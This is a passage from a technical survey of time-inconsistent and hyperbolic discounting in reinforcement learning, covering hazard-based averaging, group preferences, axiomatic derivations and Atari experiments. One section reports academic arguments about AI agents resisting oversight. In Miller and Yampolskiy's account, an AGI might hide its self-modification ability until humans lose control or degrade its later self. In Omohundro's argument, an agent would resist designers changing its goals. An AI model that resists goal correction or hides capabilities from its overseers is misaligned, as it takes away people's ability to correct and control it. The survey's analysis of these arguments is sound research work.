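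The second stage holds later behaviour fixed and uses the weights of the moment of decision, so it computes the present self's best response to the rough policy. An equilibrium policy, however, has to be a best response to itself. Ko and Huh prove that, under local regularity conditions, the final policy's distance from the equilibrium is at most a constant times the sum of three errors: how far the rough policy is from satisfying the equilibrium condition, the error in the costate, and the error in the final maximisation. More simulation reduces the costate error, but it may not remove the first error when the weights are inconsistent, because the first stage improves a mixture of totals seen from different dates.

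They tested the method on three problems with five-dimensional controls or portfolios. The table gives the average error relative to a reference solution, over ten training runs for the first two problems:

| Method | Survival weights | Hyperbolic weights, consumption | Hyperbolic weights with changing κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, a standard learning algorithm | 0.251 | 0.466 | 0.268 |
| Network fitted to the value equation | 1.11 | 0.067 | 0.264 |
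| Network fitted to a backward stochastic equation | 0.195 | 0.064 | 1.29 |
| First stage only | 0.038 | 0.232 | 0.115 |
| Both stages | 0.0145 | 0.0035 | 0.0064 |

The first column shows results for the steepest of three survival curves, in a task where the agent steers towards a target while facing a risk of termination that falls with time. Survival weights obey the product rule, so the reference in that column is an ordinary optimum, and only the other two columns test whether the method finds an equilibrium. The second stage reduces the error by a factor of about 67 for hyperbolic weights and 18 when κ changes with the date, but by a factor of less than 3 for survival weights. This is consistent with the suspicion that the first stage performs poorly when the agent's preferences at different times conflict.

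In the hyperbolic problem, Robert Merton's classic model of an investor who also consumes, Ko and Huh report a much smaller error for the investment decision, around 6 × 10⁻⁸. In the usual version of that model, the best share to invest does not depend on how the investor discounts, so the consumption error is better evidence. The comparison with PPO is also uneven, because PPO learns only from the rewards it observes, whereas the two-stage method needs a differentiable simulator or a learned model of one. Many reinforcement learning environments, including most games, do not come with a differentiable simulator.

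### Reasons to constrain a later self

Miller and Yampolskiy (2019), in *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences*, consider what precommitment would mean for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI able to do most things that people can. Their agent weights each reward by 1/(1 + delay in days). On Monday it would rather wait for 30 on Wednesday than take 16 on Tuesday, but on Tuesday it takes the 16. It therefore cannot trust its later self to carry out its plans. They argue that it also cannot simply accept that self's judgement, because if it preferred the later ranking now, that would already be its present ranking. The later self is in effect another agent with different goals, which the present agent has reason to constrain.

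One way to do so is to rewrite its own discount function. If m is the number of periods since the change, Miller and Yampolskiy propose the weights

1/(1 + delay + m)

These are hyperbolic weights counted from the date of the change, which is fixed, so they are time-consistent. On Tuesday the modified agent values the rewards at 8 and 10 and still waits.

Rewriting its weights makes the agent consistent, but how patient it becomes depends on when it does so. In the running example, an agent that rewrites its weights at step 0 will wait for the reward of 16, while one that first gains the ability at step 2 or later will make its preference for the reward of 10 permanent.

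Miller and Yampolskiy suggest that the agent might also bind its later self by reducing that self's intelligence or resources, or by corrupting its information, so that the later self would recognize the earlier one as the better decision-maker and follow its wishes. This would work badly if the later self faced situations that the earlier one had not planned for.

They list six reasons why an AGI might not rewrite its weights, at least at first. Its creators may have made this impossible. It may dislike changing its own preferences, or have an easier way to bind itself. It may hide the ability until humans no longer control it, or have something more urgent to do. Finally, the new weights depend on elapsed time, which would differ between copies of the AGI if it travelled at great speed or near a black hole.

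How much this matters depends on whether such an agent would be time-inconsistent. Miller and Yampolskiy think that an AGI whose utility function emerged unpredictably would almost certainly be inconsistent, since most discount functions are. But the number of inconsistent functions is poor evidence about which function a design process would produce, and reinforcement learning mostly uses geometric weights, which are time-consistent. The motive to bind later selves also varies in strength. By binding them, the present self gains only the difference in value between its best plan and what they would otherwise do, which was 0.11 in the running example and 1 in the three-step game. For a time-consistent agent, the difference is zero in every environment.

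Miller and Yampolskiy therefore urge designers to choose time-consistent preferences. An agent with such preferences would not modify itself to settle a disagreement with its later selves, but it could have other motives for self-modification. Miller and Yampolskiy cite an argument by the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro that an agent open to blackmail could gain by making itself visibly averse to paying blackmailers, since others would then have less reason to threaten it. The argument applies equally to an agent with geometric weights. Omohundro also argued that agents would generally try to protect their utility functions from change, because an agent with different goals would do less for the present ones. A time-consistent agent would therefore have a reason to resist if it expected its designers to alter its goals, even though it agreed with its unaltered later self about everything.

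## Mixtures of discount rates and how agents learn with them

Miller and Yampolskiy's AGI could make its hyperbolic preferences consistent by calculating its discount weights from a fixed date. Probability theory requires this if the weights represent a risk whose size the agent does not know. Hyperbolic weights are then an average of many geometric ones. The same averaging describes a group of people who discount at different rates, and algorithms that learn with hyperbolic weights also rely on it.

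### An unknown risk of ending

Recall that an agent facing a constant, known risk of death, and caring about nothing after it, discounts geometrically. If λ is the risk per unit of time, known as the hazard rate, the agent's chance of surviving until time t is e^(−λt), so γ = e^(−λ). In 1998 Peter Sozou worked out what happens if λ is constant but unknown, a result that Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019), in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, set out for reinforcement learning. Let the agent's beliefs about λ follow an exponential distribution with mean κ, so that it considers small risks more likely than large ones. Its chance of surviving until t is the average of e^(−λt) over those beliefs:

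∫ (1/κ)e^(−λ/κ) × e^(−λt) dλ = (1/κ)/(1/κ + t) = 1/(1 + κt)

where the integral runs over all λ from 0 upwards. Every single value of λ implies geometric weights, yet their average is hyperbolic.

Suppose, for example, that the agent is in either a safe environment, where it survives each step with probability 0.9, or a dangerous one, where that probability is 0.5. If it considers the two equally likely, its chance of surviving one step is 0.7, and its chance of surviving two is (0.81 + 0.25)/2 = 0.53. The first step of delay removes 30 per cent of a reward's weight, but the tenth removes only about 10 per cent of what remains. By then the dangerous environment contributes almost nothing to the average, because an agent in it would very probably be dead.

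The shape of the curve depends on the prior, the agent's beliefs before it has any evidence. If λ is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and k, the weight is (1 − e^(−kt))/(kt), which also falls slowly at long delays. If the prior excludes all risks below some minimum, the weights eventually shrink geometrically at the rate of that minimum, as in the example with two environments.

Other risks besides death fit this description. Fedus and colleagues imagine a stranger who offers someone $1 million now or $1.1 million tomorrow. Many people would take the money now, yet would choose $1.1 million in 366 days over $1 million in 365. A stranger who is still willing to pay after 365 days is unlikely to break the promise the next day. The economists Partha Dasgupta and Eric Maskin derived similar preferences from uncertainty about when a reward will arrive. Moghimi and colleagues give a financial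 version, in which today's price of a dollar guaranteed at a future date is an average over the possible paths of the interest rate.

### Updating the risk after surviving

An agent that is still alive at time s has learned something about λ. By Bayes's rule, it should multiply its prior for each λ by e^(−λs), the chance of surviving that long if λ were the true risk, and then rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1. The result is proportional to e^(−λ(1/κ + s)). This is again an exponential distribution, but its mean has fallen from κ to κ/(1 + κs). The weight that the agent now gives to a reward at time t is therefore

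1/(1 + (t − s) × κ/(1 + κs)) = (1 + κs)/(1 + κt)

At time 0 the same reward had weight 1/(1 + κt). By time s the agent has multiplied the weights of all future rewards by 1 + κs. This factor does not depend on t, so the weights meet the consistency condition. One of the earlier hyperbolic discounters stayed consistent because its κ fell over time. Survival gives a reason for that fall, since each step the agent survives is evidence that the risk is low.

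An agent with κ = 1 must choose between a reward of 10 at step 5 and a reward of 16 at step 8. If it is still alive at step 5, it expects a risk of 1/6 per step. Its chance of surviving three more steps is 6/9, so the 16 is worth 10.67 and the agent waits as planned. An agent that returns to its original prior at step 5 puts its chance of surviving those three steps at 1/4, so it values the 16 at 4 and takes the 10. The inconsistency comes entirely from ignoring the evidence that it has survived five steps.

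An agent cannot justify resetting its prior by assuming that the risk is redrawn at every step. If a new λ is drawn independently from the same exponential distribution each time, the chance of surviving one step is 1/(1 + κ) and the chance of surviving n steps is 1/(1 + κ)ⁿ, so the weights are geometric. Delay-based hyperbolic weights are therefore wrong whether the risk stays constant or is redrawn at every step. They would be right for the first evaluation of each new and unfamiliar risk, such as an offer from a stranger, but even then the agent should count from the date of the offer and update as time passes.

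Sozou's result therefore explains why someone might sensibly answer the stranger's two offers differently when asked about both at the same time. But it does not explain why someone who had planned to wait would switch to the $1 million on day 365 if the offer still stood and they had no new reason to distrust the stranger.

The model also leaves out much of what determines risk in practice. Fedus and colleagues point out that the hazard may change over time and depend on what the agent does, since some policies lead into dangerous states. An agent may also learn about the risk from evidence besides its own survival, such as a narrow escape. Its weights would then depend on its history as well as the date, so no discount matrix fixed in advance could describe them. A Bayesian agent would still be consistent, because its plan would already include what to do after each possible piece of evidence.

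### A group with different discount factors

The same arithmetic applies when several people have to choose together. Suppose an impatient person has a discount factor of 0.5 and a patient person has one of 0.9. If they judge a shared reward by the average of its values to them, its weight after a delay of t is (0.5^t + 0.9^t)/2. The agent that did not know whether its environment was dangerous or safe had the same weights.

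If the two people average their values afresh at every step, the group is inconsistent even though each member is consistent. At step 0, the group assigns a value of 3.11 to a reward of 10 at step 5 and 3.47 to a reward of 16 at step 8, so it plans to wait for the 16. At step 5, it values the same rewards at 10 and 6.83, so it takes the 10. The patient person wants to wait at both times, and the impatient person never does. At step 0, both rewards are so far away that the impatient person places little value on either, and the patient person's preference decides the group's plan. By step 5, the impatient person's preference for the 10 is strong enough to outweigh the patient person's preference for waiting.

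The group could try to avoid this by adopting a single geometric factor, such as the average of 0.7. It would then be consistent, but it would sometimes overrule a judgement that both members share. Consider a deal that pays 0.45 now, costs 1.4 at the next step and pays 1 at the step after that. Its value at discount factor x is

0.45 − 1.4x + x² = (x − 0.5)(x − 0.9)

This is zero at 0.5 and at 0.9, so both people are indifferent to the deal, but at 0.7 it is −0.04. If the deal also paid 0.02 immediately, both people would want it, but the group would refuse. The only factors that avoid a conflict over this deal are 0.5 and 0.9, and choosing either would let one person's time preference decide everything. The economists Matthew Jackson and Leeat Yariv proved more generally that a group that respects unanimous preferences and gives its members constant weights is either time-inconsistent or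 a dictatorship.

Alcalá (2018), in *On the time consistency of collective preferences*, escapes the dilemma by letting the members' weights change. Let θᵢ(t) be the weight of person i at step t and δᵢ that person's discount factor. The new weight is

θᵢ(t + 1) = θᵢ(t) × δᵢ / [sum over all members j of θⱼ(t) × δⱼ]

This is Bayes's rule with discount factors in the place of survival probabilities. For the two people, starting from equal weights, it gives:

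| Step | Patient person's weight | Group's discount factor for the next step | Step 0 weight of a reward at this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.43 |
| 4 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.36 |
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.31 |

At step 5 the group now values the 16 at 11.18 and waits for it. Its preferences are time-consistent but neither stationary nor time-invariant, because it becomes more patient as time passes. To behave this way, the group has to remember the members' current weights. If the discount factors are constant, it can instead remember the original weights and how much time has passed.

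Antony Millner and Geoffrey Heal had already found the rule that changing weights must follow if the group is to be consistent. Alcalá derived it from a model in which the members pool their capital, save part of what they produce and divide the rest. He looked for arrangements that nobody could improve on without making somebody else worse off, and found that all of them update the weights in this way. To get a single discount function for the whole group, he also needed the members' satisfaction functions to have the same curvature σ. If aᵢ is person i's initial share of consumption, the simplest case gives

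D(t) = [sum over i of aᵢ × δᵢ^(t/σ)]^σ

With σ = 1 (logarithmic satisfaction), this is the ordinary average in the table. With σ = 2 and equal initial shares, the first step's weight is 0.685 instead of 0.7. The group's preferences are consistent in both cases.

The arrangement can be hard on impatient members. With logarithmic satisfaction, a person's weight is also their share of consumption, so the impatient person's share falls from half at step 0 to 5 per cent at step 5. In the long run, every member's share except the most patient one's falls to almost nothing. Alcalá calls the updating "quite relentless". The impatient person could have accepted this at step 0 in exchange for more consumption early on, but would want to renegotiate at step 5.

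The analogy with Bayesian updating fails here. An agent that survives five steps has evidence against the dangerous environment and would be wrong to ignore it, but a group that reaches step 5 has learned nothing that counts against the impatient member. The group uses the updated weights only because it regards the original agreement as binding. Someone who thinks people deserve an equal say at every date could reasonably reject that agreement and accept some inconsistency.

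### Work and play

The objectives need not belong to different people. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, describes an agent that chooses between work and play at every step. Play earns 0.5, discounted with a factor of 0.5, and work earns 0.3, discounted with a factor of 0.9. The agent adds up the two discounted totals:

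| Plan | Value |
|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 3.18 |

The agent plays, intending to start work at the next step. At that step it faces the same table and plays again. It ends up always playing, which it ranks at every step as the worst of the four plans.

Pitis proves that this problem is general. If the objectives can have different discount factors, no aggregate preference can simultaneously satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility, be indifferent between two options whenever every objective is, and rank what to do at the next step the same way now as it will on getting there. The theorem also has technical conditions, which require the aggregation method to work for any set of objectives and to give each of them some influence.

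The proof starts from a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, which implies that the aggregate value must be a weighted sum of the values of the objectives. If the first objective ranks two plans equally and the second does not, the aggregate distinguishes them only through the second objective. Delaying both plans by one step multiplies the difference between them by the second objective's discount factor, so the aggregate must have that factor too. Swapping the two objectives shows that the aggregate must also have the first objective's factor, so the two factors must be equal.

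This is compatible with Alcalá's result. In Pitis's theorem, the ranking of plans depends on the agent's state and not on when or how the agent reached it. This amounts to time invariance, which together with time consistency forces geometric weights. Alcalá's group gives up time invariance. Pitis also gives it up, by making the rewards non-Markovian, so the reward for an action can depend on what happened before. He extends the agent's state to hold the extra information, which adds one parameter for each objective.

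The agent in the example only needs to remember that it has already played, and the updating rule produces the same behaviour. After one step, the ratio of the play weight to the work weight is 0.5 to 0.9. Valued from step 0, playing once more would gain 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and postponing work would lose 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, so the agent starts work. An agent that resets the weights compares 0.5 with 0.3 and keeps playing.

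Pitis gives the example of a household robot that serves a couple, who may well differ in their patience. Designers often merge objectives by adding up rewards under one shared discount factor. He notes that earlier work assumed equal time preferences without justifying it. Equal factors remove the impossibility, but they may misrepresent the people the robot serves. He also proposes historical discounting, a strategy that gives up some consistency for fairness between generations.

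### Building hyperbolic values from geometric ones

Hyperbolic weights are awkward for learning algorithms because the ordinary Bellman equation does not hold for them. Fedus and colleagues found a way around this in 2019, using the identity

∫ γ^(κt) dγ = 1/(1 + κt)

with γ running from 0 to 1. This is Sozou's average in another form. If λ follows the exponential distribution with mean κ, then e^(−λ/κ) is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and raising it to the power κ gives the one-step survival probability e^(−λ).

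Because values are sums of weighted rewards, the same average applies to them. The hyperbolic value of a policy is the average, over all γ between 0 and 1, of its value under geometric discounting with the factor γ^κ. Each geometric value satisfies its own Bellman equation, so an agent can learn it with standard methods. In practice, the agent learns values for a limited number of discount factors and approximates the average with a weighted sum. One neural network processes the agent's observations, and a small output layer for each factor turns the result into a value. Learning becomes unstable when a factor is very close to 1, so the largest factor is set lower than that. As a result, the approximate weights shrink geometrically rather than hyperbolically at very long delays.

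The identity requires all the geometric values to belong to the same policy. If that is the policy the agent follows, and the agent always takes the action with the highest hyperbolic value, then the policy is an equilibrium among the agent's successive selves. If each output layer instead learns the value of the best policy for its own discount factor, as in ordinary Q-learning, the sum combines the values of different policies and may not equal the value of any single policy.

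Fedus and colleagues first tested the method in a simple environment called Pathworld, where the agent's only decision is which path to take. Path i is i² steps long and has a reward of i at the end. In each test run, the environment draws a hazard from an exponential distribution with mean 0.05, and the agent may die before reaching the reward. The true expected value of path i is therefore i/(1 + 0.05i²). Agents with the matching hyperbolic weights estimated the path values with a mean squared error of 0.002. The errors of agents with a single geometric factor ranged from 0.566 to 2.809.

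An agent with a discount factor of 0.975 chose the right path but assigned the wrong values. For example, it would value a reward of 10 after 100 steps at 0.80, while the true value is 1.67. Hyperbolic weights were less accurate when κ was wrong, with an error of 0.493 for κ at twice its correct value and 0.814 for κ at half. When the hazard came from a uniform distribution with the same mean, the error was 0.235 for hyperbolic weights and 0.266 for a factor of 0.975. Hyperbolic weights therefore had only a small advantage over a well-chosen single factor when the agent had the wrong kind of prior.

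Pathworld is a fair test of whether the method computes hyperbolic values, but it cannot reveal time inconsistency, because the agent makes only one decision and so cannot reset its weights at a later one.

Fedus and colleagues added their hyperbolic discounting method to Rainbow, a strong learning agent of the time, and compared the result with the original on 19 Atari games, with three training runs each. The hyperbolic agent did better in 14 games. They then trained a version that also learned values for many discount factors but chose its actions by geometric discounting with a single factor, and it did nearly as well. They concluded that the improvement came from learning to predict rewards over several horizons, which probably helps the network to represent the game, rather than from acting on hyperbolic preferences.

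### Why the policy needs a clock

The 2019 agent combines its geometrically discounted values with the same weights at every step. If those weights represent a prior over its chance of survival, the agent returns to that original prior each time it acts. Its policy depends only on what it sees on the screen, so it must choose the same action for the same screen at the start of a game and an hour later.

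No policy of that kind can be optimal in general for date-based hyperbolic weights, because the right action can depend on when the offer comes, as in the earlier choice between 10 now and 16 three steps later. Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting*, made this argument in continuous time, according to Moghimi and colleagues, and derived a value function that depends on both the date and the state. Moghimi and colleagues call the earlier method "theoretically incoherent", because an agent that resets its objective at every step may not be maximising any single objective.

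Both groups call the missing behaviour preference reversal, which can cause confusion. They mean that the agent should choose differently at different dates, as a time-consistent agent with hyperbolic weights does, not that it should abandon a plan.

The correction to the 2019 method is small. Let γᵢ be the discount factors that the agent has learned values for and wᵢ their weights at the start. At step t, the agent should weight the values by

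wᵢ × γᵢ^t / [sum over all factors j of wⱼ × γⱼ^t]

This is the same rule used to update beliefs about a hazard and the weights of people in a group. As an episode continues, the agent relies more and more on the values with the largest discount factors. To make this adjustment, it needs to know only how many steps have passed.

### Planning backwards from a last step

Moghimi and colleagues also give an exact method for problems with a known last step, which solves the date-dependent Bellman equation by backward induction and records the best action for each state and date. If d(t) is the weight of a reward at step t, the discount factor from step t to the next is d(t + 1)/d(t). In the choice between 10 and 16 with κ = 1, the factors from step 5 to step 8 are 6/7, 7/8 and 8/9. Working back from 16 at step 8, the value of waiting is 14.22 at step 7, 12.44 at step 6 and 10.67 at step 5. Since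 10.67 exceeds 10, the policy is to wait.

Their version of the equation uses the whole probability distribution of future rewards instead of only the average. This allows for risk-averse agents, whose choices may also depend on the rewards they have already received. Such an agent keeps a running total of past rewards, called the stock, as part of its state, while an agent that cares only about the average doesn't need one. With the stock included in the state, one backward pass provably gives an optimal policy.

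The last step matters because hyperbolic one-step factors approach 1. With κ = 1, the factor is 1/2 at step 0 and 10/11 at step 9. In a problem with no last step and geometric weights, an agent can start from any guess at the values and apply the Bellman equation repeatedly. Each round multiplies the error by at most γ. That guarantee disappears when the one-step factor approaches 1.

To extend their analysis to endless problems, Moghimi and colleagues switch to geometric discounting after a planning horizon H. The procedure has three stages:

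1. Take the one-step factor at the horizon, d(H + 1)/d(H), and use it for every later step.
2. Find the best policy for this geometric tail, ignoring any aversion to risk. Since the factor is now constant, the policy can depend on the state alone.
3. Use the values of that policy as the starting point at step H, and work backwards to step 0 with the original weights.

The agent follows the date-dependent policy until step H and the stationary one afterwards. For a particular measure of risk aversion with strength β, the loss is at most

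β × (range of rewards)² × (sum of the weights from step H on)² / 8

A risk-neutral agent loses nothing, since the stationary policy is exactly optimal for a geometric tail. But the bound compares the policy with the best one for the modified weights, so it does not include any loss from replacing the hyperbolic tail with a geometric one.

A longer horizon also does little to improve the bound if the weights are plain hyperbolic. With κ = 1, the tail weights add up to 1.1 for a horizon of 9 steps and to 1.01 for a horizon of 99. The analysis assumes that the original weights have a finite sum, which for hyperbolic weights requires an exponent above 1. With an exponent of 2, the tail sum drops from 0.058 to 0.005 between the same two horizons. Moghimi and colleagues present the procedure only as a tool for analysis. Their Atari agent instead uses the corrected weights on many discount factors.

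Moghimi and colleagues illustrate the effect of hyperbolic weights with an investor who starts with 100 and can buy one goal for 100 halfway through or a goal worth twice as much for 150 at the end. Over 30 periods, hyperbolic investors with κ = 0.05 bought the early goal in 44 per cent of simulations, compared with 28 per cent for geometric investors with γ = 0.99. Only two dates bring any reward, so only the ratio of their weights matters. That ratio is 0.70 for the hyperbolic investor and 0.86 for the geometric one. A geometric investor with γ of about 0.9765 would also have a ratio of 0.70 and should make the same choices. The experiment therefore mainly shows that the hyperbolic investor was more impatient over this period. It does not establish that geometric weights cannot capture preference reversals, although Moghimi and colleagues take it as evidence for that claim.

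### Scores on Atari games

The Atari experiments provide a larger test of whether updating the weights improves learning. Moghimi and colleagues trained agents on 50 games for 10 million steps each, with three runs per game. The hyperbolic agents had κ = 0.05 and learned values for ten discount factors, the largest just below 0.999. The time-consistent agent received the number of elapsed steps as an input and used it to update the weights. The table compares it with four alternatives:

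| Alternative agent | Receives elapsed time | Games in which the time-consistent agent did better | Median improvement | Mean improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperbolic, weights reset at every step | no | 39 of 50 | 18.1% | 39.9% |
| Hyperbolic, weights reset at every step | yes | 33 of 50 | 8.0% | 15.7% |
| Learns ten factors, acts on the largest | no | 36 of 50 | 17.0% | not given |
| Learns and acts on a single factor of 0.99 | no | 40 of 50 | 51.3% | not given |

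The second row is the most informative because its two agents receive the same information and differ only in whether they update the weights. The median improvement there is less than half that in the first row, so much of the apparent benefit of consistency seems to come from giving the network a clock, which can help any agent in a game whose events depend on time.

The remaining difference could still come from greater patience, since updating the weights raises the one-step discount factor from 0.952 at the start of a game to 0.992 after 100 steps. The third row is evidence that patience is not the whole explanation. The agent in that row acts on a factor close to 0.999, so it is more patient than the time-consistent agent for most of the first thousand steps, yet it did worse in 36 games. However, it did not receive the elapsed time. A patient geometric agent that did would separate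 the two explanations, but the experiments did not include one.

The scores have other limits. Each game was run only three times, which is few given how much Atari results vary. The mean improvement over the first agent is more than twice the median, so a few games with very large gains account for much of it. The agents trained for a fifth of the usual number of frames, and Moghimi and colleagues measured returns with clipped rewards, which count a large reward the same as a small one. They also left out several especially difficult games, including *Skiing* and *Montezuma's Revenge*, where important rewards come late or rarely, so an agent's treatment of distant rewards should matter more than in most games.

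The corrected method requires little extra computation. Learning values for ten discount factors took less than 5 per cent more time than learning them for one, and updating the weights takes only a few multiplications at each step. A designer who chooses hyperbolic weights because the risk is unknown therefore has little reason to make the agent reset them.

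## Axioms that determine the form of discounting

A designer who chooses between geometric and hyperbolic weights assumes that some discounted sum of rewards can express what the agent should want. Economists, and later computer scientists, have instead started from axioms, which are conditions on an agent's preferences, and derived the form that the sum must take. Their results show that time consistency does not require a fixed γ, and that a fixed γ does not guarantee it if the agent maximises something other than an expected sum.

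### Koopmans's stationarity axiom

Koopmans (1960), in *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, considered a person who ranks endless programmes of consumption and faces no uncertainty. His postulates include continuity (a small change in a programme makes only a small difference to its utility), sensitivity (consumption in a given period matters to some choices) and stationarity:

(a, x₁, x₂, …) ≻ (a, y₁, y₂, …) exactly when (x₁, x₂, …) ≻ (y₁, y₂, …)

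Here ≻ means "is preferred to". Putting the same first period a in front of both programmes delays them by one period, and this must not change their ranking. The person makes all these comparisons at one moment, so the condition is Halevy's stationarity, extended from dated payments to whole programmes. It implies time consistency only if the person uses the same ranking again in the next period.

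Suppose also that preferences are separable across periods, the assumption that Schwarz's wine drinker violates. Utility then takes the form

U(a, x) = u(a) + γU(x)

where x is the rest of the programme. Unrolling this equation gives the geometric sum.

Koopmans derived impatience from his postulates, at least for broad classes of programmes, rather than assuming it. In the separable case, a programme that provides the same a in every period satisfies U = u(a) + γU, so (1 − γ)U = u(a). This means γ must be below 1. If γ were 1, u(a) would have to be zero for every a, and consumption would make no difference. If γ were above 1, U would equal −u(a)/(γ − 1), so someone who received something better in every period would be worse off.

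The argument assumes that every constant programme has a finite utility. Someone who cares equally about all dates cannot assign finite utilities to all of these programmes, so the derivation excludes that person by assumption. It shows that ranking all endless programmes with a utility function of this kind requires impatience, which is a weaker claim than that impatience is rational.

### When the agent learns the outcome

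In 1978 the economists David Kreps and Evan Porteus added uncertainty by studying temporal lotteries, which specify when a person learns an outcome as well as how likely it is. Suppose a coin toss at either step 0 or step 5 decides whether someone receives a reward of 10 or nothing at step 5. The expected discounted reward is the same in both cases, but a person may prefer to learn the result early or late. Kreps and Porteus allowed either preference. In their model, the value of a situation depends on the present reward and on a risk-adjusted value of the next period.

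Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz (2023), in *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria*, give the version that Larry Epstein and Stanley Zin later developed for endless problems. With r as the present reward and V′ as the value of the next state, it is

V = [ (1 − γ) r^(1 − ρ) + γ (E[V′^(1 − α)])^((1 − ρ)/(1 − α)) ]^(1/(1 − ρ))

The number α measures aversion to risk, and 1/ρ measures how willing the person is to move rewards between periods. If α = ρ, the inner exponent becomes 1 and V^(1 − ρ) is an ordinary expected discounted sum. Standard discounting therefore uses one number for both attitudes, although there is no obvious reason they should coincide.

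### A cliff walk that no fixed γ can represent

*Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (Pitis, 2019) gives a counterexample to the claim that reasonable preferences in a Markov decision process always fit a fixed γ. An agent walks forever along a cliff with a low, a middle and a high path. It can jump down one level at a time but cannot climb back up. Staying on the low path has a utility of 100, the middle path 0, and the high path 50. Routes with jumps also have utilities, and the values in the last four rows below reproduce the results Pitis reports.

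| Route | Utility |
|---|---|
| Low forever | 100 |
| Middle forever | 0 |
| High forever | 50 |
| Middle, jump to low at once | 80 |
| Middle, walk one step, then jump to low | 70 |
| High, jump twice at once | 70 |
| High, walk one step, then jump twice | 60 |

These preferences do not look irrational. The agent wants to reach the low path quickly, and if it has to stay where it is, it prefers the high path to the middle one.

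Now try to find rewards for a fixed γ, with one state for each path. Walking one step along the middle and then jumping is worth 70, and jumping at once is worth 80, so the reward for a step along the middle path must be 70 − 80γ. By the same reasoning, a step along the high path must earn 60 − 70γ. With γ = 0.9 these rewards are −2 and −3. Walking forever is then worth −20 on the middle path and −30 on the high path, so the model ranks the two in the wrong order. A different γ does not help, because the difference between the two values is

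[(60 − 70γ) − (70 − 80γ)]/(1 − γ) = −10

for every γ below 1.

### Seven axioms for sequential choice

Pitis then asks what conditions a rational agent's preferences should satisfy. The agent ranks prospects, which are pairs (s, Π) of a starting state and a policy to follow from that state. He rejects the more familiar approach of ranking trajectories, the sequences of states and actions that actually occur, because a trajectory leaves out what could have happened. For example, an agent that nearly entered a dangerous region can have a similar trajectory to one that was never close to it.

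The framework also assumes Markov preference, which means that the ranking of prospects does not depend on the date or on how the agent reached its state. This does the work of time invariance. The seven axioms are:

1. Asymmetry: the agent never prefers each of two options to the other.
2. Negative transitivity: if it does not prefer p to q, or q to r, it does not prefer p to r.
3. Independence: mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportion, leaves their ranking unchanged.
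4. Continuity: if p is better than q and q is better than r, some gambles between p and r are better than q and others are worse.
5. Irrelevance of unrealizable actions: two policies that produce the same behaviour from a state are equally good there, whatever they prescribe for situations that never arise.
6. Dynamic consistency: the agent's ranking of later policies is the same just before an action and just after it.
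7. Horizon continuity: following a policy for n steps and then switching to another has a utility that approaches the utility of never switching as n grows.

The first four are the axioms of expected utility that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern introduced. The sixth carries most of the weight here. Let aΠ mean "take action a, then follow Π", and let T(s, a) be the lottery over next states that action a produces in state s. Then

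(s, aΠ) ≻ (s, aΩ) exactly when (T(s, a), Π) ≻ (T(s, a), Ω)

The right side describes the moment after the agent has acted but before it knows the next state. The axiom does not require Π to be better than Ω in every possible next state.

The step from here to discounting takes one paragraph of mathematics. Fix s and a. Before acting, the agent ranks later policies by U(s, aΠ), and after acting it ranks them by the expected value of U(s′, Π), where s′ is the next state. By the sixth axiom the two rankings agree, and they also agree about gambles between policies. Two expected-utility scales that agree about all gambles can differ only in their zero point and their unit, like Celsius and Fahrenheit. So there must be a number R(s, a) and a positive number Γ(s, a) such that

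U(s, aΠ) = R(s, a) + Γ(s, a) × E[U(s′, Π)]

This is the Bellman equation with a discount factor that depends on the state and the action. The factor only converts between two utility scales, and the argument does not imply that it is the same for every state and action.

The equation fits the cliff walk. On the middle path, 70 = R + 80Γ and 0 = R + 0 × Γ, so R = 0 and Γ = 7/8. On the high path, 60 = R + 70Γ and 50 = R + 50Γ, so R = 25 and Γ = 1/2, which means a step earns a reward of 25 and halves the value of everything that follows.

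Pitis also proves that every ordinary Markov decision process with a fixed γ below 1 satisfies the seven axioms. Since the cliff walk also satisfies them, the axioms do not require a fixed γ. He writes that he knew of no direct axiomatic justification for the fixed-γ model as an account of general rationality.

### Discount factors above 1

The axioms also don't require Γ to be below 1 at each step. Horizon continuity only requires the product of the factors to shrink in the long run. For example, an agent might move back and forth between two rooms, with a factor of 1.2 for leaving the first and 0.5 for leaving the second. Each round trip multiplies the weight of later rewards by 0.6, so the discounted total stays finite. Benthall and Lujan describe a similar result by John Stachurski and Junnan Zhang, who recovered the standard theory of dynamic programming when the discount factor is below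 1 on average in the long run.

In two earlier derivations, Richard Meyer and Larry Epstein reached almost the same equation but with the factor capped at 1, because they assumed that the agent assigns a bounded utility to every conceivable trajectory. If some action in some state had a factor above 1, repeating it forever could have a finite utility only if its reward were zero. But then putting more and more repetitions in front of any trajectory with a non-zero utility would make the utility grow without limit, which contradicts the assumption.

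Pitis replies that many of these trajectories are impossible. A chess player need not evaluate a game in which White plays the same pawn move forever. In the two-room example, the agent cannot leave the first room twice in a row, so the problematic sequence never occurs. The reply seems right for environments that rule out such trajectories. If an agent can indefinitely repeat an action with a discount factor above 1, horizon continuity itself causes problems, so the two positions differ less in practice than they first appear to.

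### An ordinary MDP with the same best policy

Most reinforcement learning software expects a fixed γ. Pitis shows that, for any γ from 0 up to but not including 1, there is exactly one reward function that makes an ordinary Markov decision process (MDP) agree with the agent's utilities for optimal behaviour. He calls the result the optimizing MDP. If U* is the utility of acting optimally, the rewards are

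R(s, a) = U*(s, a) − γ × E[U*(s′)]

This formula solves the Bellman equation for the rewards instead of the values. The optimal policy stays optimal, and its value in every state equals its true utility. With γ = 0.9, the formula gives the rewards of −2 and −3 for walking along the cliff, so the optimizing MDP correctly recommends jumping at once.

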